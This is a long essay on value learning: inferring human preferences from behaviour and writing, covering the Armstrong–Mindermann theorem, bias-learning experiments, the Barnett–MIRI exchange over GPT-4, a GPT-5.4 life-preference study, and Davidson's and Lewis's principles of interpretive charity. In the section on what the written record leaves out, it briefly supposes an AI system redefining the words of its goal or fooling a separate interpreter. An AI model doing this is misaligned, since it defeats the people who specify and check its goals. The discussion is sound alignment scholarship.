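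Wanting to lose is less far-fetched in an example from Armstrong and Mindermann. Alice, a poker player, holds a full house, which beats any hand Bob could have except four tens. She calls his bet. She may want the money and believe that his hand is weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe that he has the tens. The post *Poker example* points out that her call rules out some combinations of beliefs and preferences, but no belief or preference on its own.

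In practice, one could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but note that interpreting her this way already requires many assumptions about people. They also suggest examining how she decides. If she works out her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she seems to be playing for money. If she judges her chances from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad, she seems to be playing for Bob. Her actions alone don't provide this evidence. But the parts of a brain aren't labelled, so to use the evidence, somebody has to know which part of the process represents the cards and which represents the chances.

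A commenter called Veedrac objects on more philosophical grounds that even if simplicity can't distinguish two mathematical functions, it might still distinguish two physical people, one who competently pursues a good outcome and one who "nega-competently" pursues a bad one. Armstrong replies in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that a preference is an interpretation that people adopt for some purpose, not a fact about the world. Veedrac answers with an analogy to temperature. Simplicity favours neither a scale that gives hotter things higher numbers nor one that gives them lower numbers, but some things really are hotter than others.

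Veedrac seems right that the theorem does not show preferences to be a matter of interpretation. It limits what a learner can infer from behaviour and simplicity, but there may still be a fact about a person's preferences that the learner can't infer. The thermometer analogy also supports Armstrong's argument, though. People know which end of a thermometer's scale means hot because they have touched hot things, and a learner that has only behaviour has no equivalent of touch.

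People regularly work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" include beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* suggests that they belong to an evolved capacity for empathy, which developed alongside the goals it helps people to guess. That origin is speculative, but a machine without this capacity could predict people perfectly and still model them as fully rational.

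### Learning the mistakes from data

If nobody can list all the ways in which people go wrong, perhaps a machine can learn them from examples. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tested this idea. In its example, a graduate student starts writing a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes the student's bias is hyperbolic discounting might wrongly infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

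Shah and colleagues accept Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and ask how few assumptions a learner needs to add. Both their methods assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One method learns how the person plans from some tasks in which the person's rewards are already known. The other assumes that people are close to optimal. It starts with a neural network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together until they match the person's behaviour.

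The experiment used simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One type planned perfectly, five had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and six more were noisy versions of these. Each method used 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers scored each method by planning as well as possible for the rewards it had inferred, then measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

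Learning the biases helped. The method with some known rewards earned 89.5% on average, and the one that started close to optimal earned 86.4%. The same kind of network earned 79.7% when it assumed noisy rationality and 67.0% when it assumed perfect planning.

When the researchers also removed the near-optimal start, leaving the network free to find any planner and rewards that matched the behaviour, its predictions improved. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72.4% of actions in new grids, up from 63.6% with that start. But the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum, down from 88.5%. Anyone who chose between the two versions by their predictions would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. The score was also 2.6% for all twelve types, which suggests that the inferred rewards depended little on how each type behaved.

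In an introduction to a later posting of Armstrong's argument, Rohin Shah notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It does not clearly cover the complexity penalties used in machine learning, though he takes it to suggest that they would fail too. The network in the experiment had a mild penalty of this kind but still failed without the near-optimal start.

A planner learned by a neural network is also less accurate than an exact algorithm. When the simulated person planned perfectly, inference with an exact algorithm earned 98.1%, about eleven points more than the method with known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of learning biases, but their detailed results are more mixed. The exact algorithm did better than both learning methods on all six types without noise, but it earned only 8.7% on two of the noisy types, and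 its average over all twelve was 71.9%.

Real people are harder to study, since nobody can look up their true rewards to check the answer. This also limits the method that relies on known rewards, because outside a simulation someone has to judge what a person wanted in the example tasks, which is the judgement the machine was supposed to learn.

A person's bias can help a learner infer what they value, but only if the learner knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so the learner can't infer anything about the rewards from that choice. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so a learner that knows the person is an optimist can tell which reward is larger.

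### Mistakes as the price of limited thinking

Another proposal is that many apparent mistakes may come from people making the best use of their limited time and attention. If so, the learner could use a theory of those limits to choose the right planner. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely difficult in practice. They add that the proposal wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

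The reply about evolution applies to the claim that biases were optimal in our ancestors' environment. Someone could instead claim that people make the best use of limited thinking for their own goals. The learner would then have to separate people's limits from their wants. Suppose Ana values talking to her father at 3 but doesn't call because the effort of getting started counts for 4 against it. Those numbers are the same whether the effort is a limit or "effort" is her word for not wanting to face him. An assistant that dials for her would help her in the first case but push her into what she was avoiding in the second.

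### How much a learner has to add

A commenter on Armstrong's post thinks that a learner could get most of what it needs from obvious facts. For example, the commenter once picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, so a learner can discard any reward function that ranks the stabbing higher. Armstrong agrees that a few constraints like this exclude many reward functions, but doubts that they are enough to leave a safe one. He argues that anyone who added enough constraints would in effect have written the right reward function by hand. Neither shows how many constraints would be enough.

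The constraint about the knife is itself a normative assumption, because it presupposes that making the sandwich was not a blunder. The commenter shares this assumption, so although a learner needs some normative assumption, it need not be alien to the person. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a learner cannot get the assumption from behaviour, but leaves open where else it might come from.

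The most obvious way to tell values from mistakes is to use the person's own view of which of their actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting that view, because people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and people tend to overlook their own biases. Still, if Ana regards her missed calls as lapses and the learner assumes the same, it has added content to her values without imposing its own. The learner could not have found that assumption in her phone record, but it might have found it in something she wrote.

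## What human text adds to behaviour, and what it leaves open

Ana's phone record is consistent both with her wanting to call her father and with her preferring not to. Her writing may help distinguish the two, because people write about many things that a record of their actions doesn't show. They say what they want and why they acted as they did. They also express regret, make excuses, and argue about whether other people's failings were lapses or choices.

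LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that language conveys much more about people's beliefs and desires than their behaviour, gaze or gestures do. People can combine words to describe a goal as precisely as they like. Ana's phone records only whether she called her brother, but she can explain that she would call more often if he didn't always pick up. LaCroix concludes that people and machines need linguistic communication to align their values robustly, or at least benefit greatly from it. But that argument is about parties who communicate with each other, and a learner that reads an old diary can't ask the diarist what she meant.

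Regret is especially useful for telling values from mistakes. In an earlier post, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong suggests that regret is one of the main reasons people see themselves as having certain values. He also distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about an action. If Ana writes "I wish he had been at home", she regrets the outcome. If she writes "I knew I should ring, and I watched television instead", she regrets her own choice, which is evidence that she considers it a mistake.

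Excuses are informative in a similar way. "I fell asleep" excuses a missed call because people agree that falling asleep is weak evidence of what someone wants, while "I couldn't be bothered" doesn't excuse it. A large collection of excuses and the replies to them therefore contains a rough theory of how people's wants lead to behaviour, which people use every day to interpret each other.

These judgements can draw quite fine distinctions. Armstrong's post considers the experiments in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, which almost everyone calls a bias. If the seller's insult or compliment changes what the buyer will pay, that looks less like a bias. If the exchange is also broadcast to the world, Armstrong would call the change perfectly rational. The behaviour follows the same pattern in all three cases, but people differ in how reasonable they think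 it is to care about each cause. People's writing about insults and random numbers can show this difference, which wouldn't appear in a table of prices.

### Borrowing the missing assumption

In 2023, Armstrong argued that language models can supply the normative assumptions that behaviour lacks. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing has learned descriptions of those assumptions, both stated and implied, and its users can get it to apply them. The assumptions then come from the people who wrote the text, so no designer has to spell them out.

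Armstrong again used chess as his example. Stuart Russell had objected that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov was trying to lose a game he won against Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agreed, but recalled playing against his own young daughter. He had sometimes tried to lose without making it obvious, but won anyway because she missed the trick he had left for her. So a player who wins after some weak moves may have wanted to win or to lose, and observers use the context to tell which.

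Armstrong tried this on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to beat the computer, given his standing and the prize money. When the opponent was Kasparov's daughter, it answered that he probably cared more about encouraging her than about winning. Armstrong also asked about someone who shouts insults at people. GPT-3 first answered that this person did not seem to want to help them. When he questioned it further, it answered that the insults might be meant to help if the people had done something wrong.

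These were a few examples with answers obvious to most people, so they show only that the model had some judgement. Armstrong claimed no more than that, and expected later models to do better.

A commenter proposed using a language model to predict behaviour from goals, rather than to infer goals from behaviour. Written inferences from what people did to what they wanted are rare and often inaccurate, because goals are harder to put into words than behaviour. A learner could use the model to estimate how likely Ana's behaviour would be if she wanted contact and how likely if she didn't, then apply Bayes' rule. In the terms of inverse reinforcement learning, the language model would serve as the planner. The idea is attractive because a model trained on thousands of accounts of procrastination has some basis for not treating ten missed Sundays as ten refusals.

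Armstrong's argument makes the needed assumption much smaller, but does not remove it. A system can predict what people write about each other's motives whether or not those accounts are true, just as it can predict the text of horoscopes. Somebody has to decide to treat the accounts as a guide to what people really want, and that is also a normative assumption, though a mild one that nearly everybody shares.

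The borrowed assumptions also come from people in general, who may differ from Ana. Perhaps her family cares a lot about missed birthdays but not about missed calls. A learner that applies the usual view of missed calls would then be adding an assumption she does not share. Whether it imposes that view on her depends on how it responds when she explains what missed calls mean in her family.

### Reading "I miss him"

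Writing is also behaviour. Ana chooses what to put in a letter just as she chooses whether to call, and a planner that reverses her aims could fit her letters as well as it fits her phone record. To learn from the letters, a system needs a model of why people write what they do, including how sincere they are and how convention shapes their words.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the learner starts from even odds on whether Ana wants contact with her father, and the phone record has left those odds unchanged. She then writes "I miss him" in a letter to a friend. The learner believes that people who want contact write this in 30% of such letters, and people who don't want it in 5%. The new odds are:

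(0.50 × 0.30) / (0.50 × 0.05) = 6

One sentence brought the odds to six to one, a probability of 6/7 or about 86%, which twelve weeks of phone records could not do.

Suppose instead the learner believes that children write "I miss him" because it is the expected thing to write about a father. It then expects people who don't want contact to write it in 30% of letters, the same rate as people who do. The probability stays at 50%, so Ana's sentence provides no evidence here, although it counted for a lot in the other calculation.

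A sensible learner would be unsure how strong the convention is. If it gives each of these two beliefs a probability of 0.5, the chance that someone who doesn't want contact writes the phrase is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.175. One letter then raises the probability that Ana wants contact to 63%.

More letters of the same kind hardly help. If every letter contains "I miss him", the learner can soon dismiss the possibility that Ana doesn't want contact and isn't following a convention. But she may still be following a convention without wanting contact, so the probability that she wants contact rises towards two thirds and never passes it.

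A less predictable sentence would help more. Suppose Ana writes that she is saving up a story about the neighbour's dog to tell her father. Few people would write this, but if those who want contact are ten times as likely to write it as those who don't, the learner's probability that she wants contact rises from 50% to 91%. The factor of ten is also a judgement about people, since a dutiful daughter might save up stories to get through a call she dreads.

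*Normative assumptions* objects to dealing with insincerity by labelling the lies and half-truths in a collection of statements and training a system to discount them, because the labels are just more human answers. People who mislead others about their values may also mislead them about whether they were honest, and if other people do the labelling, the system learns the labellers' biases.

In the same post, Armstrong asks whether anyone would accept defining human values as whatever machine learning extracts from a great many statements about values and statements about those statements. He thought this would be somewhat useful but would probably fail badly in unusual cases. Developers now make language models in a similar way, training them on human writing and then adjusting them with human feedback.

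### What the written record leaves out

People who write about a subject are rarely typical of everyone it affects. Suppose 90 of every 100 adults want contact with their fathers, and the 10 who don't are nine times as likely to write about it. Half of the resulting texts will come from people who don't want contact. A learner that treats those texts as a fair sample will start at even odds that someone like Ana wants contact, when it should start at nine to one. With the first set of numbers above, "I miss him" would raise its estimate to 86% instead of 98%.

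The learner can correct for this if it has data on who wrote what and who wrote nothing. That data is often missing, and for most of history the great majority of people wrote nothing. What survives from those who did write also depends on what their families and archivists thought worth keeping.

People also leave out what they take for granted. Most people share de Font-Reaulx's wish not to have a scorpion in his bedroom, but almost nobody writes it down. Ana may never have written that she would be sorry if her father were hurt. People almost always leave that sentence out, whether or not they would be sorry, so a learner can infer almost nothing from its absence. A learner that ranked her values by how often she mentioned them might put her father's safety below his taste in television.

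Text partly makes up for this, because people write about obvious values when something threatens those values. A learner can work out what people took for granted from the accidents and betrayals in news reports, complaints and novels. Text gives it less evidence about situations that nobody has faced. For example, until someone imagined a machine that fills the world with smiling animatronic figures, nobody had a reason to write that these would be a poor substitute for happy people.

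Armstrong's reservation about his own method was that it works on descriptions of behaviour and goals, so a system might use the phrase "ensure human flourishing" fluently without meaning what people mean by "human" and "flourishing". People also have no definition of these words that covers every future situation, so the system would have to extend their meanings to new situations as people would.

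One commenter thought this was hardly a problem, because text carries a great deal of information about the world. For example, "dogs are mammals" is a more common sentence than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. Armstrong replied that even a system with an accurate picture of the world could have an incentive to change what its words mean once they define its goal, since flourishing is easier to ensure if "flourishing" can come to mean something easier to achieve. The commenter answered that this happens only if the system pursuing the goal also controls how the words are interpreted. Armstrong replied that if the interpreter were separate, the system would have an incentive to fool it.

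The commenter is probably right that language models learn a lot about the world from text. But "flourishing" is a harder word than "mammal", because people who agree on all the facts about a life can still disagree about whether the person flourished. Text shows a learner the different ways people use the word. If the learner applies one of them to everybody, it has added something that many people would reject.

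### The argument over GPT-4

By 2023, language models were answering everyday moral questions well enough that people disagreed about what this proved. Barnett (2023) claimed in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that OpenAI's GPT-4 was already fairly good at extracting preferences from human data. He was addressing the "value identification problem", which is to specify a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do. He argued that GPT-4 could do this with an accuracy approaching an average person's, and in a form that people could read and check.

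Barnett addressed the claim to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about advanced AI, and in particular to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had both described the problem as difficult. He cited a talk in which Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the scene a fairly realistic picture of AI because Mickey's instruction left out other things he cared about. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI systems not to understand them.

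Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting people's judgements. He said the hard part was getting values into the machine's preferences, and that the complexity of human values mattered because it made this harder. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if anyone could build the machine but don't remove the main obstacle to building it. Barnett answered that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was disputing.

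Soares pointed out that the abstract of his paper on value learning had warned that a machine might understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. He also objected, more directly to the idea of learning values from text, that knowing someone should call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre is easy compared with finding concepts that remain good when a very powerful machine pursues them as far as it can. Answering moral dilemmas as well as a person does not achieve this, because people can't name such concepts directly either.

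Soares thought that careful people might get there indirectly, by pointing a machine at whatever they would conclude after long reflection. But if the machine relied on a language model's picture of human reflection, small errors in the picture could grow into large errors in the conclusions. Barnett thought GPT-4 could nearly match what ordinary people could do here, and asked for something that models would still be unable to do in a few years. Soares predicted that a model trained only on writing up to 1990 would not make such indirect proposals when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He admitted that this tested the ability only loosely.

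Another participant suggested that Barnett used "human values" to mean what people say when asked, while MIRI meant what people would conclude after something like ideal deliberation. This difference explains much of the disagreement. Barnett was broadly right about everyday cases under his definition, although he relied on general experience with GPT-4 and reported no measurements. Good answers to everyday questions are weak evidence about values in MIRI's sense, because nobody has a record of what people would conclude after such deliberation.

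The positions have changed less than the models in the several generations since GPT-4. Looking back after a year, Barnett regretted his wording but not his claim, which he restated to say that language models usually do what their users mean, unlike the rigidly literal machines of the old thought experiments. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) maintains that a system can pass an ethics test without having human values. It describes both choosing the right goal and getting any particular goal into a machine as unsolved problems, and the second as more fundamental.

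The essay *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) restates the optimistic case with more caution. It argues that people can now convey what they mean and want to a computer, which they could not do ten years earlier, so researchers can at last make progress on the problem. But it warns that the results are brittle, since users can trick models into ignoring their training and models sometimes fail without being tricked.

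So the remaining dispute is mostly about whether a machine would be motivated to act on the values it can describe. But Soares's worry about reflection is still about learning, and better answers to everyday dilemmas have not settled it.

### Choosing between two lives

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that provides the kind of measurement missing from the argument over GPT-4. Americans read pairs of short life stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers then gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and told it to answer as an adult American.

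The researchers built the pairs from 28 basic stories of three to five paragraphs each, varying details such as income, age at death (from 60 to 90) and whether the story mentioned hardship at work. The paper's sample story, which the survey did not use, is about Mia, who plays in a folk band with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The main analysis used 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the US adult population. GPT-5.4 could not have copied the survey results, because they were unpublished when it made its choices.

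Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about two thirds of the time, a correlation of 0.33 when it answered at once and 0.36 when it reasoned first. GPT-5.4's choice therefore predicted a random American's choice better than another random American's choice did.

A predictor can match a person's choices better than another person does just by consistently choosing what most people choose. Suppose 71% of people pick the more popular life in each pair. Someone who always picks the popular life will match a random person 71% of the time, but two random people will match only 59% of the time (0.71² + 0.29²). People were also inconsistent, making the same choice only 74% of the time when they saw the same pair again four weeks later.

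Abdel Haq and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for this inconsistency and for real differences in taste. They estimate that GPT-5.4 identified what most people truly preferred in 86% of pairs when it answered at once, and in 92% when it reasoned first. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, so the data are consistent with accuracy anywhere from the mid-60s to 100%.

A harder test is whether GPT-5.4 made the same trade-offs as people. For each of the 28 basic stories, the researchers calculated how much income the life was worth compared with the average story. The values from GPT-5.4's immediate answers tracked the human ones closely, with an R² of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect fit). When GPT-5.4 reasoned first, R² fell to 0.58.

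The same thing happened with individual features of a life. Relative to income, the immediate answers put about 45% more weight on a longer life than people did, and about 31% less on hardship at work. Neither gap was statistically significant because the estimates were so noisy. When GPT-5.4 reasoned first, it put about 127% more weight on a longer life than people did, and that gap was significant.

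So the version that predicted people's choices better was worse at recovering how much they valued things. This is a milder case of what Shah and colleagues found with their neural network, because both versions here captured a good deal about people's values.

The order of the two stories influenced the immediate answers about five times as strongly as it influenced people's, and in the opposite direction. Preferring a story because of its position is not a view about how to live. The researchers recorded the order, so they could separate this effect from the others, but it still shows that a model's choices, like people's, have causes that are not values.

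Abdel Haq and colleagues do not claim that GPT-5.4 understands human preferences in any deep sense. They also can't be certain whether it recovers people's preferences or reproduces biases that look like preferences, since its answers and people's could share the same mistakes. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the result came from human writing alone, because OpenAI also trained the model with human feedback.

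A learner can predict a choice without knowing the reason for it. Suppose a survey did include Mia's story. One person might turn down her life because she died too young, another because she had no children and a third because she spent so much of her earnings on boots, and all three would give the same answer. Varying the age at death would show how much age matters on average, but not what a particular reader thought the life lacked. A learner that got the reason wrong could keep predicting well until it had to help that reader change something.

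GPT-5.4 also seems to have learned the preferences of a typical American rather than those of individuals. Its predictions did not improve meaningfully when the researchers told it each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, or when they added the person's answers to eight questions about their attitudes to things like money, work and risk. They suggest this may be because many of the texts such models learn from reveal little about who wrote them. For Ana, this means a language model can give a good estimate of what most people would mean by "I miss him", but may not be able to use the details that make her different.

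## Charity: why an interpreter reads some of its own beliefs into a speaker

A learner that reads Ana's letters knows what English words mean. The American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined an interpreter without that advantage, a linguist who arrives among people whose language nobody has ever translated. She has no bilingual guide and no related language to help her. She can observe only what people say and what is happening around them when they say it.

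The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes a linguist who hears a speaker say "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. She reasons that in his position she would have said "Lo, a rabbit!", and tentatively adopts that as the translation. Her first translation therefore assumes that the speaker notices and remarks on the same things she does.

### Translations that no evidence can separate

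The linguist may be wrong simply because she hasn't seen enough. Perhaps "gavagai" covers hares as well as rabbits, or means "food". She can check by noting whether speakers use the word when they see a hare or eat other food.

Quine was interested in rival translations that a linguist could never tell apart by listening to speakers. Suppose one linguist translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" and a rival translates it as "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a rabbit part still attached to the rest. To refute the rival, the first linguist points to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks in the local language whether this is the same gavagai as that. The speaker says yes. An ear and a foot are different parts, so the rival seems to be wrong. But her question used the local word for "same", which she also had to translate. If that word means "belongs to the same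 animal as", then "yes" is the right answer on the rival's translation too.

This can happen because the evidence is about whole sentences. Nothing the speaker does shows directly how his sentences divide into words, or which local word matches which English one. The linguist has to guess, and she tests her guesses together, as one translation manual for the whole language. A change to one entry can therefore offset a change to another. Quine concluded that rival manuals could fit everything a speaker says and everything he would say if prompted. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem has the same form, since a change to the planner can offset any change to the reward function.

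An interpreter can treat a speaker well without knowing whether he is talking about rabbits or their parts. Sentences about values are more worrying, because nothing like a passing rabbit prompts people to say them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the further a sentence is from what both people can see, the more ways there are to explain why a reasonable speaker might believe it when the interpreter thinks it false.

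### Two unknowns and one observation

Donald Davidson, whose mentor was Quine, argued that the linguist's predicament arises in all understanding, even between neighbours who share a language.

1. Whether someone holds a sentence true depends on what the sentence means to them and on what they believe.
2. At the start, an interpreter can tell which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances, but she knows neither the meanings nor the beliefs.
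3. Many combinations of meaning and belief would produce the same pattern of assent.
4. So she can find the meanings only by assuming something about the beliefs, or the beliefs only by assuming something about the meanings.
5. She has no independent access to the meanings, but she does have a view of what is true in the speaker's surroundings.
6. She must therefore begin by supposing that the speaker is mostly right, by her own lights.

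Davidson called a speaker's assent a "vector of two forces", belief and meaning. Someone who says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit goes by might mean "rabbit" and have good eyesight, or he might mean "hedgehog" and mistake every rabbit for a hedgehog. Watching him respond to more rabbits won't help a linguist decide. She translates the word as "rabbit" because she assumes that people are usually right about animals in plain view.

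Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity. He later said the word "charity" was a misnomer, because he thought of the assumption as a condition for understanding people at all, not as a kindness to them. He took the phrase from N. L. Wilson, who had used it for a rule about names. Under Wilson's rule, a name refers to whatever makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true (Jackman 2003, *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*).

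One of the two parts of Davidson's principle is coherence, the assumption that the speaker reasons more or less logically. If a speaker assents to two sentences joined by a certain word but won't assent to one of them on its own, the linguist should conclude that the word doesn't mean "and". Jackman quotes Quine's description of this practice: "We impute our orthodox logic to him, or impose it on him". Quine saw nothing wrong with this, since a translator needs some basis for interpretation.

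The speaker's behaviour can still change how the linguist translates any particular word, including the word for "and". But on Davidson's view, no behaviour could lead the linguist to conclude that the speaker is thoroughly illogical, because someone without a fair degree of consistency has no thoughts to interpret.

Correspondence is the assumption that the speaker believes what the interpreter would believe in the speaker's position. It applies most strongly to sentences about things they can both see, but it allows for mistakes. In an example from *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* (Ludwig, 2020), a companion says "Lo, a rabbit" when the interpreter can see that the animal is a hedgehog. Translating his word as "rabbit" has worked well until now, and he can't see the animal's head from where he stands, so it makes more sense to conclude that he is mistaken than to change the translation.

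Some philosophers object that people attribute false and even inconsistent beliefs to each other all the time. The hedgehog case answers part of this objection, and Jackman answers more of it by giving the most weight to the commitments a speaker would keep if he found that they conflicted with others. His example is someone who feels water dripping from air conditioners and calls it "rain". An interpreter who simply counted true beliefs would take "rain" to include the drips. But most people would stop calling the drips rain if they looked up and saw the air conditioners, so on Jackman's view the word keeps its usual meaning and they were wrong about the drips.

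### Humanity, and Lewis's two constraints

In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed a different rule, called the principle of humanity. An interpreter following it attributes the beliefs and desires she supposes she would have in the speaker's circumstances, whether or not the beliefs are true. Suppose a medieval villager accepts as true a sentence that seems to mean "The sun goes round the earth". An interpreter who simply maximises truth has a reason to translate it as "The sun crosses the sky". Under Grandy's rule she can attribute the false belief, because she would have held it herself in that village. Davidson came close to this in his more careful statements, since he also allowed interpreters to attribute errors they could explain.

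David Lewis posed a wider form of the problem in 1974. An interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and surroundings, but nothing about what he thinks or what his words mean. She has to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings together from those facts. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) sets out the two constraints that Lewis placed on the beliefs and desires.

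- Rationalisation: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. In the terms of decision theory, no alternative should have a higher expected utility for him than the action he takes.
- Charity: Karl and the interpreter should share a method of learning from experience and a set of basic values. Given her experiences, the method should lead to roughly her beliefs, and given his, to roughly his. Given each person's beliefs, the values should lead to roughly that person's desires.

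Lewis's version of charity does not require Karl's beliefs to be true, because someone who has heard only false reports will form false beliefs even by a good method. Lewis held that if several interpretations tie for best, it is indeterminate which is true. He guessed that at most one interpretation could satisfy both constraints perfectly, but offered no proof.

Elliott defends Lewis partly by arguing that critics rely too heavily on the 1974 paper, which Lewis came to think "too behaviouristic". In Lewis's later work, the most important principles are those of "fit", which match mental states to their typical causes and effects, including what a person would do given evidence they never receive. For example, Karl may count as afraid of clowns because he would run from someone with a red nose and silly shoes, even if he never meets one.

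The later work also includes principles of humanity, which mainly break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. They favour attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the person's life, and they loosely limit what anyone can want for its own sake. Lewis gave "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud" as an example of a desire outside those limits.

### A man who puts honour above his life

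These rules give different results for a speaker whose values differ sharply from the interpreter's. Suppose the interpreter thinks that nothing is worth more than staying alive. She meets a man who has taken in a guest. Armed men come and offer to spare him if he hands the guest over. He refuses, though this leaves him only a 10% chance of surviving. He explains that whoever gives up a guest loses his *veth*, a word she has not yet translated.

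She considers three translations. The numbers are invented and show how much each option would be worth to him.

| Meaning of *veth* | What he values | What he believes | Refusing | Handing the guest over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour | Survival 10, honour 20 | Giving up the guest would cost him his honour | 1 + 20 = 21 | 10 |
| His neighbours' protection | Survival 10 | Without it he would have a 5% chance of surviving | 1 | 0.5 |
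| His place in heaven | Survival 10, heaven 100 | Giving up the guest would cost him heaven | 1 + 100 = 101 | 10 |

Refusing comes out best in every row, so Lewis's Rationalisation constraint cannot choose between them. But only "honour" gives the host a value that the interpreter rejects. The other translations give him her own values and explain his refusal by what he believes. (She would want to go to heaven too, if she thought it existed.)

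Suppose she also knows that three men in the village have handed over guests and are still alive, although nobody will speak to them. The village priest teaches that such men lose their place in heaven, but she does not believe him.

If charity covers only beliefs, it favours the translation "honour". The interpreter can agree that men who give up guests lose their honour, while thinking that honour isn't worth dying for. With the other translations, she would think the speaker's sentence false. Interpreting him as right about the facts therefore preserves the difference in their values, because she cannot attribute his refusal to a factual mistake.

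Davidson later extended the principle to values. In a 1984 essay that Ludwig quotes, he wrote that an interpreter must match up the speaker's values with her own, not in everything but "in enough to give point to our differences". Under this wider principle, "honour" is a better reading in that it makes the host right about the facts, but a worse one in that it gives him a value the interpreter rejects, while "heaven" gives him a value she accepts but makes him wrong about the facts. Davidson accepted that an interpreter sometimes has to attribute an attitude she dislikes to make better sense of the person elsewhere. She may therefore conclude that the host prizes honour above life, but the principle also gives her a reason to look for another explanation.

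The result of applying Grandy's rule depends on how much of the host's life the interpreter imagines as her own. If she pictures only the armed men at her door, she would hand the guest over, and she has to look for an unusual belief to explain why the host doesn't. If she pictures growing up in a village where people shun men who give up their guests, she may find that she would refuse too. The phrase "in the speaker's circumstances" doesn't specify which she should imagine.

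Lewis's 1974 version of charity is the most likely to erase the difference. It assumes that both people share the same basic values, so it traces differences in their desires to differences in their beliefs. "His neighbours' protection" fits poorly, since a sensible method of learning would not lead the host to expect death when three men like him are alive. "Heaven" fits well, because the priest has taught it to him all his life. The interpreter would conclude that he wants what she wants but has heard different things about how to get it. If no priest had ever taught this, she would not have that explanation, and "honour" might be the best compromise.

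Lewis's later principles handle the case better, because they take account of what the host would do in other circumstances. If he lost his faith and would then hand over a guest, "heaven" fits better, but if he would still refuse, "honour" does. An interpreter could rescue "heaven" by supposing that some part of his faith would survive any evidence, and would then have to use the principles of humanity to choose between the two readings. But prizing honour, unlike craving a saucer of mud, is a reasonable attitude for someone with his history.

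### Whether interpretation needs shared values

Davidson extended charity to values because beliefs and values both have objects, which an interpreter has to identify. She can do this only by finding things that affect both her and the speaker, and by assuming that those things lead the speaker to want roughly what they lead her to want.

Ludwig objects that desires don't help an interpreter start interpreting a language as beliefs do. Someone who believes that the moon is full usually does so because it is full, so the interpreter can look up and see what the belief is about. But a person may want a full moon on any night of the month. Desires function to change the world rather than match it, so they don't vary with what is in front of the person. An interpreter finds out about desires indirectly, by asking which ones would make sense of the person's actions given their beliefs. This requires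 the interpreter and the speaker to agree on many facts, but not on what is worth wanting.

In Robert Myers's defence of Davidson, people's desires respond to their beliefs about what they have reason to do, and charity applies to those beliefs as it does to beliefs about the moon. His example is a chess player who wants to win but has no inclination to unnerve her opponents, because she plays to develop a skill and winning that way would not develop it. Ludwig replies that her desire for the skill can explain this without any separate belief about reasons. If she wants the skill more than anything she might gain by unnerving people, fair play has the higher expected value for her. On his account, her judgement that the skill is worth having just expresses that desire.

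Ludwig's objection seems right about the host. The interpreter has to agree with the host that there is a guest, that armed men are outside, and that refusing will probably get the host killed, or she couldn't say what the two of them disagree about. But she doesn't have to think that honour is worth more than life. Even if Myers is right, two people can share many beliefs about reasons and still disagree about this one.

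### Starting from perception instead

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that interpretation need not be charitable, even about beliefs. He thinks requiring charity would have an absurd consequence. Anyone whose words made sense would have mostly true beliefs, so the sceptical question of whether people might be wrong about the whole external world, or about other minds, would not arise.

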